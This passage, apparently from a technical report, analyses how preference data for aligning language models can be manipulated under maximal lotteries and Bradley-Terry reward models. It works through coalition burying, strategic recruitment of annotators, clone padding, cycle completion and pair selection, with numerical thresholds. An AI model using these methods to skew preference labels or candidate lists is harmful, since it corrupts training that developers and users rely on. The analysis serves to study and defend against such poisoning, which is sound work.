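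Planning an attack can be provably hard under other voting rules. Faliszewski and colleagues report that bribery is hard under Copeland voting, and they cite an earlier result on coalitions of just two voters. If a tie is worth a fraction of a point other than one half, deciding whether the two can make their candidate win is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Faliszewski and colleagues also show that when ties are worth half a point, recognising when the chair can succeed is NP-hard for every standard type of constructive control.

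The closest result for maximal lotteries is in *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (Brill, Freeman and Conitzer, 2021), which studies games where some payoffs are fixed and a designer chooses the rest. For preference data, the designer corresponds to an attacker who controls all the labels on some pairs and none on the others. In one example with four actions, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and only the result between a and d is open. If the designer lets a beat d, only a and c can have positive probability. If d beats a instead, there is an equilibrium in which all four have probability 1/4. The result between a and d therefore decides whether b can have positive probability, even though b is not part of that comparison.

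These indirect effects are hard to trace when there are many actions. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether the open majorities can be set so that a target enters the bipartisan set. A related problem, in which the attacker can set the open margins anywhere between −1 and 1 while the fixed ones are −1, 0 or 1, is also NP-complete. Real preference data can contain unanimous and tied pairs, so the hardness extends to maximal lotteries with full margins, at least for an attacker with this kind of control (own deduction).

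Finding an approximately optimal attack is also hard in general. A fast method that always achieved at least 1 percent of the highest possible probability for the target would find a positive probability whenever one was achievable, and so would solve the NP-complete problem. Brill, Freeman and Conitzer use this argument to rule out any such guarantee, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

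The same theorem resolves part of the question that the work on margins of victory leaves open. In the weighted version, giving a comparison a prohibitively large weight has the same effect as fixing it. Finding the minimum-weight set of changes that brings a response into the bipartisan set is therefore NP-hard when weights can differ (own deduction from the two papers). This doesn't settle the case of a coalition that submits whole rankings, because each ranking affects every pair at once and has to be consistent. None of these papers proves hardness for maximal lotteries under those conditions.

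This hardness could protect an election even where manipulation is possible, if nobody can compute how to do it. Faliszewski and colleagues trace this argument to work by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick around 1990. Faliszewski and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy in most cases, but they argue that the evidence on typical cases was still too limited, since it often assumed a particular distribution of votes.

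Later results give more reason for doubt. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong study responses that can reach every other response through a chain of at most four wins. Computing their margin of victory is NP-hard. In large random tournaments, though, the smallest change that removes a winner almost always either makes it lose every comparison or makes one rival win every comparison, so a simple formula gives the margin. For the bipartisan set, Brill, Freeman and Conitzer wrote the search as an optimisation problem that maximises the target's probability and used a standard solver. On random games with some open results, this was much faster than trying every combination, even for fairly small games. Random instances may be easier than real ones, so neither finding shows that real attacks are easy to plan.

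For a prompt with few candidate responses, the attacker can check every possible effect of its reports instead of relying on typical cases. A maximal lottery depends only on the margins, and a coalition of 30 can split its votes on each pair in 31 ways. With three responses there are three pairs, so the coalition can produce at most 31³ = 29,791 different margin tables, and a computer can solve them all almost immediately. With four responses there are six pairs and at most 31⁶, or about 890 million, tables, which is still feasible. With ten responses there are 45 pairs, which allow far too many tables to check them all (own calculations).

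Similar theorems exist for other rules. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) concerns two rules that, like maximal lotteries, start from pairwise majorities. Fixed-parameter tractable here means that the computing time grows steeply only with the number of candidates, so the problem stays manageable with many voters if there are few candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues prove a similar result for control under Copeland voting.

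Hardness can also hinder the developer more than the attacker. An attacker needs only one set of false labels that works, and can use more than the minimum if the minimum is hard to find. A developer who wants to guarantee that no 50 false labels could make a given response appear has to rule out every set of 50.

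## How a minority gains by creating a majority cycle

An outsider who edits the data can flip whichever labels keep a target response t from winning, but a coalition of annotators often has no such labels to flip. Suppose a is the Condorcet winner and every coalition member honestly ranks t first. The members already vote for t in every comparison that includes it, so they cannot improve t's margins by lying. They can only falsify comparisons between other responses.

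Replacing a with a different Condorcet winner won't help all of them either. For a response r to beat a, at least one member who prefers a has to report preferring r, and that member is worse off if r then gets probability 1. So for every member to gain when there are no ties, the false reports have to leave a majority cycle and no Condorcet winner (own argument). *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) cites a related theorem by Campbell and Kelly. If the number of voters is odd and there is always a Condorcet winner, choosing that winner is strategyproof, meaning no single voter can gain by misreporting. The only other strategyproof rules are dictatorships and rules under which some alternative can never win.

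### Burying the winner

The members create the cycle by burying a. They honestly rank t over a over b, and they report t over b over a. Write u for a's honest lead over b, d for a's lead over t, and e for t's lead over b. If the coalition is a share k of all annotators, its lie reduces a's lead over b from u to u − 2k. Once k is larger than u/2, b beats a by v = 2k − u. Now a beats t, t beats b and b beats a, and the earlier formula for three-way cycles gives

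p(t) = v/(v + d + e), p(a) = e/(v + d + e), p(b) = d/(v + d + e).

Each additional false label between a and b increases v and therefore t's probability, even though t is not in that comparison. A developer who suspected a campaign for t and audited only the comparisons that include t would find no false labels (own deduction).

The attack needs t to beat b. If b beats t as well, the lie makes b a Condorcet winner and gives the coalition its least favourite response with certainty. The attack also works much better when d and e are small. To give t a probability of q, the coalition needs a share of

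k = ½ · [u + (d + e) · q/(1 − q)]

of the annotators. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 45 rank t over a over b, 10 rank a over t over b, and 45 rank b over a over t. All three leads are then 0.10. If 15 of the 45 who like t best bury a, t gets 0.5, and if all 45 do so, t gets 0.8. With leads of 0.01, a tenth of these shares would be enough (own calculations).

Whether the members gain from the lie depends on how much they like a. Suppose they value t at 1, b at 0 and a at some number w in between. The lie moves probability from a to t and b in the ratio v to d, so the members gain if w is less than v/(v + d). The margin e does not affect this condition because it changes how much probability a loses but not the ratio in which t and b share it (own calculation).

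### A near-tie among three groups

Kim and colleagues use a population in which all the margins are tiny. Three groups rank a, b and t first, respectively, and make up 1/3 + x, 1/3 − x and 1/3 of the population. Each group splits evenly over how to rank the other two responses. The margins are m(a,b) = 2x, m(a,t) = x and m(t,b) = x, so a is the Condorcet winner.

Now let a share z of all annotators, drawn from the group that likes t best, move a from second place to last. Response b beats a by v = 2z − 2x once z exceeds x, and the formula gives

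p(t) = (2z − 2x)/(2z − 2x + x + x) = 1 − x/z.

With x = 0.01 and z = 0.05, t's probability rises from 0 to 0.8. For 3,000 annotators, the groups have 1,030, 970 and 1,000 members, and the table shows what happens as more of t's supporters lie (own calculations). The last column gives the value of a below which lying benefits them, on a scale where t is worth 1 and b is worth 0.

| Annotators who lie | Probability of t | Probability of a | Probability of b | Lying pays if a is worth less than |
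|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 31 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 45 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A coalition that is only just large enough to create the cycle harms itself, unless its members care about almost nothing except t. With 31 liars, b beats a by two votes, and nearly half of the probability goes to the response the coalition likes least. An organiser who plans for 150 members and gets 31 would do better to cancel the manipulation, unless the members have such extreme preferences.

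The table stops at 500 because the other half of t's supporters already rank b over a and have nothing to change. Kim and colleagues calculate the case where all 500, or their equivalent, lie. The probability of t is then 1/2 at x = 1/12 and approaches 1 as x approaches 0, although only a third of the annotators like t best. They use this to prove that maximal lotteries violate every limit of the kind they propose, which would tie a group's power to its size.

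Burying promotes t less efficiently than the methods open to an outsider. Response a leads t by 1,515 to 1,485, so an outsider could give t probability 1 by flipping 16 of the 1,515 labels that favour a, given access to the file, or by bribing 16 of the annotators who prefer a to t. The coalition needs 150 members to reach 0.8 because they already vote for t over a (own calculation). Under Borda scores, which the reward-model pipeline follows, the same 150 lies would make b the winner.

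The example also depends on an electorate so close to indifferent that a fresh random sample of 3,000 honest annotators would put t ahead of a about three times in ten (own calculation). But a coalition can deliberately produce the result it wants on any prompt where it knows the leads are small.

A KL penalty weakens the attack. In the regularised game, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(w/τ), where w is its win rate against the policy and τ is the penalty's weight. If the starting model gives each response 1/3 and τ is 0.01, the probabilities under honest reports are 0.507 for a, 0.307 for t and 0.186 for b. After 150 lies, they are 0.086 for a, 0.473 for t and 0.441 for b. Compared with the unregularised lottery, t gains far less and b gains more, so lying benefits only members who value a below about 0.4, whereas without the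 penalty the threshold is 0.89 (own calculation).

### When the mix of annotators changes

Near-ties can also arise when nobody is close to indifferent. In an example by Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users compare three language models. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6 (80 percent to 20). English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3 by 0.6, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin.

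If English speakers make up a share α of the pooled data, model 1's margin over model 3 is 0.6·(2α − 1). Above one half, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery is (1, 0, 0). Below one half, there is a cycle, and the formula for three-way cycles gives

p = (1, 1 − 2α, 1)/(3 − 2α).

When α is just below one half, the lottery is almost exactly (1/2, 0, 1/2), so model 3's probability jumps from 0 to 1/2 as α crosses the threshold. The lottery then changes smoothly, to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) at α = 0.25 and to 1/3 each when all the users speak Spanish (own calculations).

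This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a developer has 510 English-speaking and 490 Spanish-speaking annotators, and every annotator compares every pair. Recruiting 21 more Spanish speakers who answer honestly would take half of the probability away from model 1. This form of control would be hard to recognise as an attack because the new annotators are real people giving sincere answers.

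Model 3 benefits immediately because it overtakes the winner. As soon as a Condorcet winner loses a comparison and a three-way cycle forms, the winner and the response that overtook it share nearly all the probability, and the third response has almost none. In a burying attack, the third response is the coalition's own favourite, which is why 31 liars were not enough in the near-tie example.

Khalaf and colleagues also divide votes from LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of anonymous models, into four groups by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery for the pooled votes gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse with some language groups. Opinions on real leaderboards therefore vary by language, as in the example. An attacker would need to know whether the pooled votes were close to a tie before deciding whom to recruit, and this result does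 not show that.

### Which gains the theorems rule out

Economists have proved several results about incentives under maximal lotteries. Some seem to rule out the attacks above, so the definitions matter. The results differ in who departs from honest voting, whether that person lies or abstains, and what counts as a gain.

*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) assumes that a voter prefers one lottery to another if, when one outcome is drawn from each, the first lottery is more likely to give the outcome she ranks higher. How much she prefers that outcome doesn't matter. In the table, a change to a lottery she prefers in this sense is called a pairwise-comparison gain. The rows on strong and weak strategyproofness follow *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024), which uses expected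 utility.

| Property | Who deviates | What it rules out | Do maximal lotteries have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong strategyproofness | One voter, by lying | Higher expected utility for at least one set of utilities that fits her ranking | No |
| Weak strategyproofness | One voter, by lying | Higher expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking | No |
| Pairwise-comparison strategyproofness | One voter, by lying | A pairwise-comparison gain | No |
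| Weak PC1-strategyproofness | One voter, by lying | A pairwise-comparison gain when the outcome is certain before or after the lie | Yes |
| Group participation | Any group, by abstaining | A pairwise-comparison gain for the group, averaged over its members | Yes |

A five-voter example from Brandt and colleagues shows how a single voter can gain by misreporting her ranking. Two voters rank a over b over c, two rank b over c over a, and one ranks c over a over b. The maximal lottery selects a with probability 0.6 and b and c with probability 0.2 each. If one of the voters who rank b over c over a reports c over a over b, the lottery selects c with probability 0.6 and a and b with probability 0.2 each. In independent draws from the two lotteries, she prefers the new outcome with probability 0.52 and the old one with probability 0.2.

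Ranking her favourite response, b, last does not change its probability, because that probability depends on the margin between c and a, and she ranks c over a in both her honest and false reports. The lie moves 0.4 of the probability from her worst response to her second-best, so it raises her expected utility whatever her exact utilities are (own calculation). Brandt and colleagues cite a finding that, in most profiles where every response loses to some other response, some voter can make a pairwise-comparison gain by misreporting.

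Weak PC1-strategyproofness protects a Condorcet winner only against one voter at a time. Suppose the number of voters is odd and a is the Condorcet winner. Then a leads every other response by at least one vote, and a single voter can change any lead by at most two. By misreporting, she can put responses she likes less than a ahead of it by at most one vote. Those she likes more than a still trail it by at least one vote, because she was already voting for them. A lottery that doesn't lose to a must therefore put at least as much probability on responses she likes less than a as on responses she likes more. In the near-tie example, a single voter who misreports would cut a's lead over b from 60 votes to 58 without changing the outcome.

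The same reasoning gives a limit for coalitions. Suppose k voters share a ranking, a leads every response they like less by at least U votes, and it leads every response they like more by at least D votes. After any lie, the responses they like less can be ahead of a by at most 2k − U votes, and those they like more are still at least D votes behind. For the new lottery not to lose to a, the probabilities have to satisfy

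D · (probability of something better than a) ≤ (2k − U) · (probability of something worse than a).

A pairwise-comparison gain is therefore possible only if 2k is larger than U + D, however many responses there are. A single voter never meets this condition, because U and D are each at least 1. In the near-tie example, U is 60 and D is 30, so the coalition needs more than 45 members, which agrees with the table of liars above. The condition is not sufficient, because t also has to beat b (own derivation).

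### Why abstaining doesn't help when lying does

The only guarantee that covers groups is that no group of voters benefits by abstaining, which Brandl and Brandt list among the attractions of maximal lotteries. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) defines this property for general lottery preferences: taking part must never reduce a group's welfare. The paper proves that every rule that maximises voters' total welfare satisfies it.

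For maximal lotteries, the proof is short if margins are counted in votes. Let p be the lottery when the group votes and q the lottery when it abstains. Among all voters, p doesn't lose to q, because p is maximal for the full electorate. Among voters outside the group, p doesn't beat q, because q is maximal for them. The margin among all voters is the outsiders' margin plus the group's margin, so p cannot lose to q within the group. This means that a random member of the group is at least as likely to prefer an outcome drawn from p as one drawn from q.

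The near-tie example satisfies this. If the 150 coalition members abstain, a and t each lose 150 votes against b. Response b then leads a by 90 votes and t by 120, and wins with certainty. The coalition gets its second choice by voting honestly, its last choice by abstaining, and its favourite with probability 0.8 by lying (own calculation). The theorem compares only honest voting and abstaining.

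Even as a guarantee about abstention, it relies on ignoring how strongly people feel. Take seven voters, of whom

- 2 rank t over a over b,
- 1 ranks t over b over a,
- 2 rank a over t over b,
- 2 rank b over a over t.

Response a is the Condorcet winner when everyone votes. If the two voters who rank t over a over b abstain, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the lottery gives t and a probability 0.2 each and b probability 0.6. These two voters are then three times as likely to get b, which they rank below a, as t, which they rank above it, so they are worse off by pairwise comparison. But their expected utility rises if they value t at 1, b at 0 and a at less than 0.25 (own calculation). Brandt and colleagues cite a proof that voters can gain by abstaining, in the sense that their expected utility rises for some utilities consistent with their rankings, under every Condorcet-consistent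 rule, meaning every rule that always gives a Condorcet winner probability 1.

Group participation encourages turnout in an election, but it is also a drawback for the developer of a labelling platform. It implies that someone who opens more fake accounts, all reporting their owner's honest ranking, never ends up worse off in the pairwise-comparison sense. The extra accounts may achieve nothing, though, because one more voter often can't change the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries therefore fail strict participation, under which a voter who could be better off must gain by joining.

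Brandl and Brandt describe a procedure with repeated rounds. In each round, a random voter chooses between two random alternatives, and her choice becomes the decision for that round. Over time, the winners' frequencies approach a maximal lottery. A voter who cares only about the current round should choose honestly, but one who also cares about later rounds may be able to skew them. Annotators who want to influence a trained policy are like the second voter, because their comparisons affect only that policy.

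### Why such rules cannot be fully strategyproof

Calculating the lottery differently would not solve the problem. By Gibbard's 1977 theorem, random dictatorships are the only rules that are both strongly strategyproof and ex post efficient. A rule is ex post efficient if it gives no probability to a response that everyone ranks below another. As Brandt and Lederer point out, random dictatorships are poor at finding compromises, and they do not guarantee that a Condorcet winner is chosen.

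For rules that do guarantee this, a population of three annotators is enough for a proof (own argument). Strong strategyproofness requires that if an annotator keeps her first choice and reorders only the responses below it, her first choice keeps the same probability. If that probability rose, an annotator who cared about little else would gain by the change. If it fell, someone whose honest ranking was the changed one would gain by reversing it. Now let the three annotators rank

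- t over b over a,
- a over t over b,
- b over a over t.

This is a majority cycle. If the first annotator swaps b and a, response a becomes the Condorcet winner and t has probability 0, so t must already have had probability 0 in the cycle. If instead the second annotator swaps t and b, response b becomes the Condorcet winner, so a must have had probability 0. If the third swaps a and t, response t becomes the Condorcet winner, so b must have had probability 0. But the three probabilities must add up to 1, so no rule can satisfy all three conditions.

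Burying exploits this conflict. Brandt and Lederer report another result by Gibbard, that a rule is strongly strategyproof if and only if it is localised and monotonic. A rule is localised if swapping two neighbouring responses in a ranking never changes the probability of a third, and monotonic if moving a response up never lowers its probability. Maximal lotteries are not localised, since the third response's probability, v/(v + d + e), changes when annotators swap a and b. They are not monotonic either, which is why some of a's supporters in the earlier cycle of 100 annotators could raise a's probability by ranking it second.

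Brandt and Lederer cite joint work with Romen which proves that a strongly strategyproof rule, which fully protects against lying, can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of at most 2/m when there are m responses. With ten responses, that is 0.2. According to *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022), the randomised Copeland rule is the only strongly strategyproof rule that treats voters and responses equally and reaches this limit. It makes each response's probability proportional to the number of majorities it wins. Under this rule, a would get 2/3 and t 1/3 in the near-tie example, and burying would move probability from a to b without adding any to t (own calculation).

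Requiring less than full protection against manipulation helps only a little. Brandt and Lederer prove that, with five or more responses, no rule that treats responses equally and uses only the margins can be both ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof. Their proof uses three voters, whose rankings are a, b, e, c, d; b, c, e, a, d; and e, c, a, b, d. The maximal lottery gives a, b and e a third each. If the second voter buries e by ranking it below a, the lottery gives a, b and c a third each. Her second choice replaces her third, so she gains for any utilities consistent with her ranking. Changing only the formula applied to the margins will therefore not prevent such manipulation, unless the new formula favours some responses or sometimes produces one that everybody considers worse than another.

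With three responses, Brandt and colleagues show that a rule is pairwise-comparison strategyproof if it chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise gives each response probability 1/3, with some adjustments for ties. Without ties, this is the same as a maximal lottery computed from only the signs of the margins. Under this rule, the 150 liars in the near-tie example would raise t's probability to 1/3 instead of 0.8, and they would gain only if they valued a below 0.5 (own calculation). However, Brandt and colleagues also prove that with four or more responses and an odd number of at least five voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule allows some voter a pairwise-comparison gain. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) gives a similar result for expected utility. With four or more responses, no Condorcet-consistent rule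 deters all voters from lying, even if it has to deter only those whose utilities follow one particular pattern, such as equal steps from each response to the next.

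## Adding and duplicating candidate responses

Suppose every annotator answers honestly and the attacker controls only the list of responses they compare. The attacker might write some of the candidates, decide how many to sample from each language model, or run the filter that removes some. Candidate lists are often lopsided even without an attacker. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) points out that language models usually write the answers and that some of those answers look much alike.

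### When a new response changes the lottery

Let p be the maximal lottery for responses a, b and c, and suppose a response x is added. Nobody's opinion of the old responses changes, so none of them beats p on average. Therefore, p remains a maximal lottery unless x beats it on average. If p beats x on average, however narrowly, x gets probability 0, because any lottery that gave x a positive probability would lose to p (own derivation).

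An example from Brandl and Brandt has 900 voters, of whom

- 375 rank a over b over c over d,
- 300 rank c over a over b over d,
- 225 rank d over b over c over a.

The first three responses form a cycle and get probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Response d loses to each of them by 675 to 225, so it gets probability 0, and adding a hundred more responses like it would not change the lottery. A new response can get probability 0 even if it beats one of the responses in the lottery. For example, a response that beats a by 0.3, ties with b and loses to c by 0.25 has an expected margin of 0.3/3 − 0.25/2 = −0.025 against the lottery (own calculations).

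Deleting a response with probability 0 also leaves the lottery unchanged, but deleting any other response can change it completely. In the example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so whoever runs the filter can give any of the three probability 1 by deleting the one that beats it. Deleting response a raises b's probability from 1/6 to 1 and requires no false labels (own calculation).

Weak additions are harmless only if annotators compare them with the responses in the lottery. If pairs without comparisons get a margin of 0, a response that nobody has compared with anything ties with every other response. Always choosing it then passes the test, even if it is nonsense (own deduction). Requiring a minimum number of comparisons per pair would prevent this too.

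### Padding the list against a reward model

Weak additions can change the result of the reward-model pipeline because its scores follow Borda scores, which count wins over weak opponents as well as strong ones. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a to b. An attacker who wants b to win adds x, a worse version of b. The 60 rank a over b over x, and the other 40 rank b over x over a (own calculations):

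| Response | Share against a | Share against b | Share against x | Borda score without x | Borda score with x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| b | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| x | 0.40 | 0 | – | – | 0.40 |

Response a still beats both of the others by 60 to 40, so the maximal lottery still gives it probability 1. But b now has the highest Borda score, even though x loses to both a and b. When a larger majority prefers a to b, more responses must be added to put b ahead. If 90 of the 100 annotators prefer a, adding nine worse versions of b is enough, since b's score is then 9.1 and a's is 9.0.

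An attacker can sometimes change the Borda ranking without adding a new response. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score as an average over the distribution from which the developer draws candidates, so the ranking can depend on how often each candidate appears. In the 60–40 example with x already on the list, b overtakes a once x makes up more than 20 percent of the sampled candidates, assuming that a and b split the rest equally. Sampling x more often doesn't change the expected margins, so the maximal lottery stays the same (own calculation).

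Duplicates can also distort the gaps between scores. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which agent A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. If the list contains ten copies of B, Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, predict that A beats C only about 63 percent of the time. With a KL penalty, the gaps between scores determine how strongly the trained policy favours one response over another, so the distortion matters even if the order stays the same.

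Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust to approximate clones. Approximate clones are responses that are close under some distance measure and that every annotator values almost equally, such as two answers that differ by one synonym. They propose giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. They tested this on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, using two data sets, one of which had added clones. The clones changed the standard reward model considerably more than the weighted one.

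The weighting would also stop the attack on the 90–10 majority, as long as b and its nine worse versions together get no more weight than a (own calculation). But the attacker could then write versions of b that the distance measure treats as very different. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the developer's choice of numerical representation for text.

### Copies and near-copies

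Maximal lotteries handle exact copies without any weighting. A copy of a ties with a and has the same margins as a against every other response. The two can split a's old probability in any way without changing any expected margin, so the new lottery passes the test and the other responses keep their probabilities (own derivation). In the example with 900 voters, a and two copies of it would share the 1/3 that a had alone.

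Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding variants of a response also leaves the weights of the other responses unchanged if no variant does better than the original against any opponent. Their proof covers a broader class of lotteries that includes maximal lotteries. For a maximal lottery, the result also follows from the test above, because a lottery that doesn't lose to the original can't lose to a variant that does no better against any opponent.

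A near-copy of a response can take all the original's probability if a slim majority prefers it. Suppose response a leads every other response by at least 0.1, and the attacker submits a more polished version of a that also recommends a product. If 501 of 1,000 annotators prefer the new version to a, and its margins against the other responses differ from a's by less than 0.1, it becomes the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1 (own calculation). Since the majority honestly prefers the new version, the change harms them only if they have missed something, such as a false claim about the product.

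Near-copies can also change the probabilities of unrelated responses. Halpern and colleagues warn that this can happen however close the copy is. Suppose 501 of 1,001 annotators prefer b to a, so b has probability 1. The attacker adds a′, a near-copy of a, and the annotators' rankings are now as follows:

- 500 rank both a and a′ over b,
- 500 rank b over both a and a′,
- 1 ranks a′ over b over a.

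Of the first 1,000, let 501 prefer a to a′. Each of the three comparisons then ends 501 to 500:

| Margin of row over column | a | a′ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/1001 | −1/1001 |
| a′ | −1/1001 | 0 | 1/1001 |
| b | 1/1001 | −1/1001 | 0 |

This is a cycle with equal margins, so each response has probability 1/3. The probability of b falls from 1 to 1/3, even though all but one of the annotators rank a and a′ next to each other. The result would be the same with a million and one annotators and even closer copies, because the lottery depends only on the ratios between the margins (own example).

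This works only because b's lead over a is tiny. If a share s of annotators rank another response between a and a′, the two copies' margins against any third response differ by at most 2s. A Condorcet winner that leads a by more than 2s therefore also beats a′ and keeps probability 1. If the original lottery is unique, the effect on unrelated responses shrinks to zero as s does, because maximal lotteries vary continuously with the margins wherever they are unique (own deductions). No degree of similarity is safe for every population, but most near-copies will have little effect in a population without near-ties.

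Choosing another voting rule may not remove the problem. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) studies rules that pick a single winner and are immune to exact copies. With four or more candidates, none of them is immune to approximate copies, however strict the definition of "approximate" is.

A KL penalty smooths out the effect of tiny margins, but it also makes the policy depend on the starting probabilities. If two responses tie and the starting distribution is uniform over the list, each gets probability 1/2. If a copy of one is added, that response and its copy get 2/3 between them (own calculation), so the regularised policy is no longer immune to copying. However, a real language model already assigns some probability to every wording, and adding a paraphrase to the comparison data doesn't change those probabilities.

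### Completing a cycle

An attacker who wants to promote an existing response t, which loses to the current winner a, can add a response that beats a but loses to t. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, give an example with three voters. Two of them prefer a to t, so a has probability 1. Then x joins the list, and the voters rank

- a over t over x,
- x over a over t,
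- t over x over a.

Every voter still ranks a and t as before. But x beats a by two votes to one, and t beats x by two votes to one, so there is now a cycle and each response gets probability 1/3. Adding x, which loses to t, has therefore raised the probability of t from 0 to 1/3. Ghasemi and colleagues count every majority win equally, whatever its margin, but all three margins here are 1/3, so the unregularised Nash policy also gives each response 1/3 (own check).

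The example shows that maximal lotteries are not regular. A rule is regular if adding a response never raises the probability of an existing one. Random dictatorship is regular, since a new response can only take first places away from the old ones. But no rule that always follows the majority between two responses can be regular. In the cycle above, t loses to a, so t would have probability 0 if they were the only two responses, and regularity would keep it at 0 when x was added. By the same argument, a would have probability 0 because it loses to x, and x because it loses to t, but the three probabilities must sum to 1 (own argument).

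This failure is consistent with Kenneth Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective comparison between two options to depend only on how individuals compare those two. The best choice from a longer list can still differ from the best choice from a shorter one. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes maximal lotteries as the first method shown to satisfy both independence of irrelevant alternatives and invariance to copies.

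The attack can give t a probability much higher than 1/3. The cycle has the same form as in a burying attack, with x in place of b. If a leads t by d, t leads x by e, and x leads a by v, then t's probability is again v/(v + d + e).

The attacker therefore wants x to beat a by as much as possible and lose to t by as little as possible. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 10 rank a over t over x, 42 rank t over x over a, 42 rank x over a over t, and 6 rank x over t over a. Then a beats t by 52 to 48, t beats x by 52 to 48, and x beats a by 90 to 10. Adding x to a list of a and t raises t's probability from 0 to 0.91. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, so the three margins d, v and e sum to at most 1, and adding one response to a list of two can only raise t's probability to less than 1 − d. If a leads t by 60 to 40, the limit is 0.8 (own calculations).

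The attacker has to produce a response x that most annotators prefer to the current winner a, and get annotators to compare x with both a and t. If the current policy is a mixture, x has to beat that mixture on average. The new response also has to lose to t, which may be the harder requirement, because a response good enough to beat a will often beat t too. In that case x gets probability 1 and t stays at 0. The attacker therefore needs a prompt on which majority preferences can form a cycle, and has to predict those majorities.

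An attacker who can write a response that beats a would often do better to put their own message into it. Completing a cycle makes more sense when the attacker can't change the target. For example, someone whose model loses to the leader on a leaderboard might enter a second model that beats the leader but loses to their first model. Khalaf and colleagues note that developers can easily release several closely related versions of a model, though a version too similar to the owner's first model is unlikely to beat a leader that the first model loses to.

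This attack is also harder against a policy that writes open-ended text than against a fixed list of candidates, such as a leaderboard. The policy can already produce any response in principle, so adding x to the comparison data doesn't add an option to the game. It can only change what the preference model predicts about x, and the policy must still generate x often enough during training to learn from those predictions. A KL penalty makes this harder. If the starting model is a million times less likely to write x than a, and the penalty's weight is 0.01, x needs a win rate against the policy about 0.14 higher than a's to become equally likely (own calculation).

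## The same coalitions against a reward model

A coalition that buries the Condorcet winner can't change the result of a maximal lottery until it reverses a majority. The reward-model pipeline compares total scores, so a coalition can change its result without reversing any majority. This often makes a reward model easier to manipulate. In some populations, though, a lie that works against a maximal lottery can't make the coalition's favourite response win under a reward model, and may make its least favourite win instead.

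### Why fitted scores follow Borda scores

Suppose every pair of responses has the same number of labels and each response can have any score. Write s(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so that the Bradley-Terry model predicts a preference share of s(r(a) − r(b)) for a over b. Three steps show that the best-fitting scores put the responses in the order of their Borda scores:

1. If r(a) rises slightly, the log-likelihood changes at a rate proportional to the sum of P(a over y) − s(r(a) − r(y)) over all the other responses y. At the best fit this rate is zero. The predicted shares for a therefore add up to the same total as its actual shares, which is its Borda score.
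2. Let F(x) be the sum of s(x − r(y)) over all responses, this time including a itself. Including a adds s(0) = 1/2, so F(r(a)) is a's Borda score plus 1/2. The same function F works for every response.
3. F increases with x, so a response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Kim and colleagues prove the result in much the same way. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in the first step to Ernst Zermelo. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduce a 2024 version for learning from human feedback.

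An example from Kim and colleagues shows what the fit does. With letters in place of their numbers, out of 100 annotators

- 30 rank a over t over b,
- 45 rank t over a over b,
- 25 rank b over a over t.

Response a beats t by 55 to 45 and b by 75 to 25, and t beats b by 75 to 25. The Borda scores are 1.30 for a, 1.20 for t and 0.50 for b. The fitted model predicts that a wins about 0.536 of comparisons against t and 0.764 against b. Both are slightly wrong, but they add up to a's Borda score of 1.30, as the first step requires (own calculation).

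### What uneven sampling changes

If some pairs have more labels than others, each term in the first step must be multiplied by the number of labels on its pair. The second step then fails, because each response has its own version of F. However, Halpern and colleagues show that if the developer draws both candidates independently from the same distribution, the fitted scores still follow a Borda score, with each opponent weighted by how often the developer draws it.

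Without such a pattern, the choice of pairs can decide the winner. In the earlier cycle of 100 annotators, 65 prefer a to b, 75 prefer b to c and 60 prefer c to a. The response with the highest fitted score is

- b, if annotators compare all three pairs equally often,
- a, if nobody compares c with a,
- c, if nobody compares b with c.

Whoever assigns the comparisons can therefore produce any of the three winners without false labels. A maximal lottery computed from raw counts has the same weakness. If a missing pair gets a margin of 0, the lottery that always chooses *a* passes the test in the second case, and the one that always chooses *c* passes in the third (own calculations).

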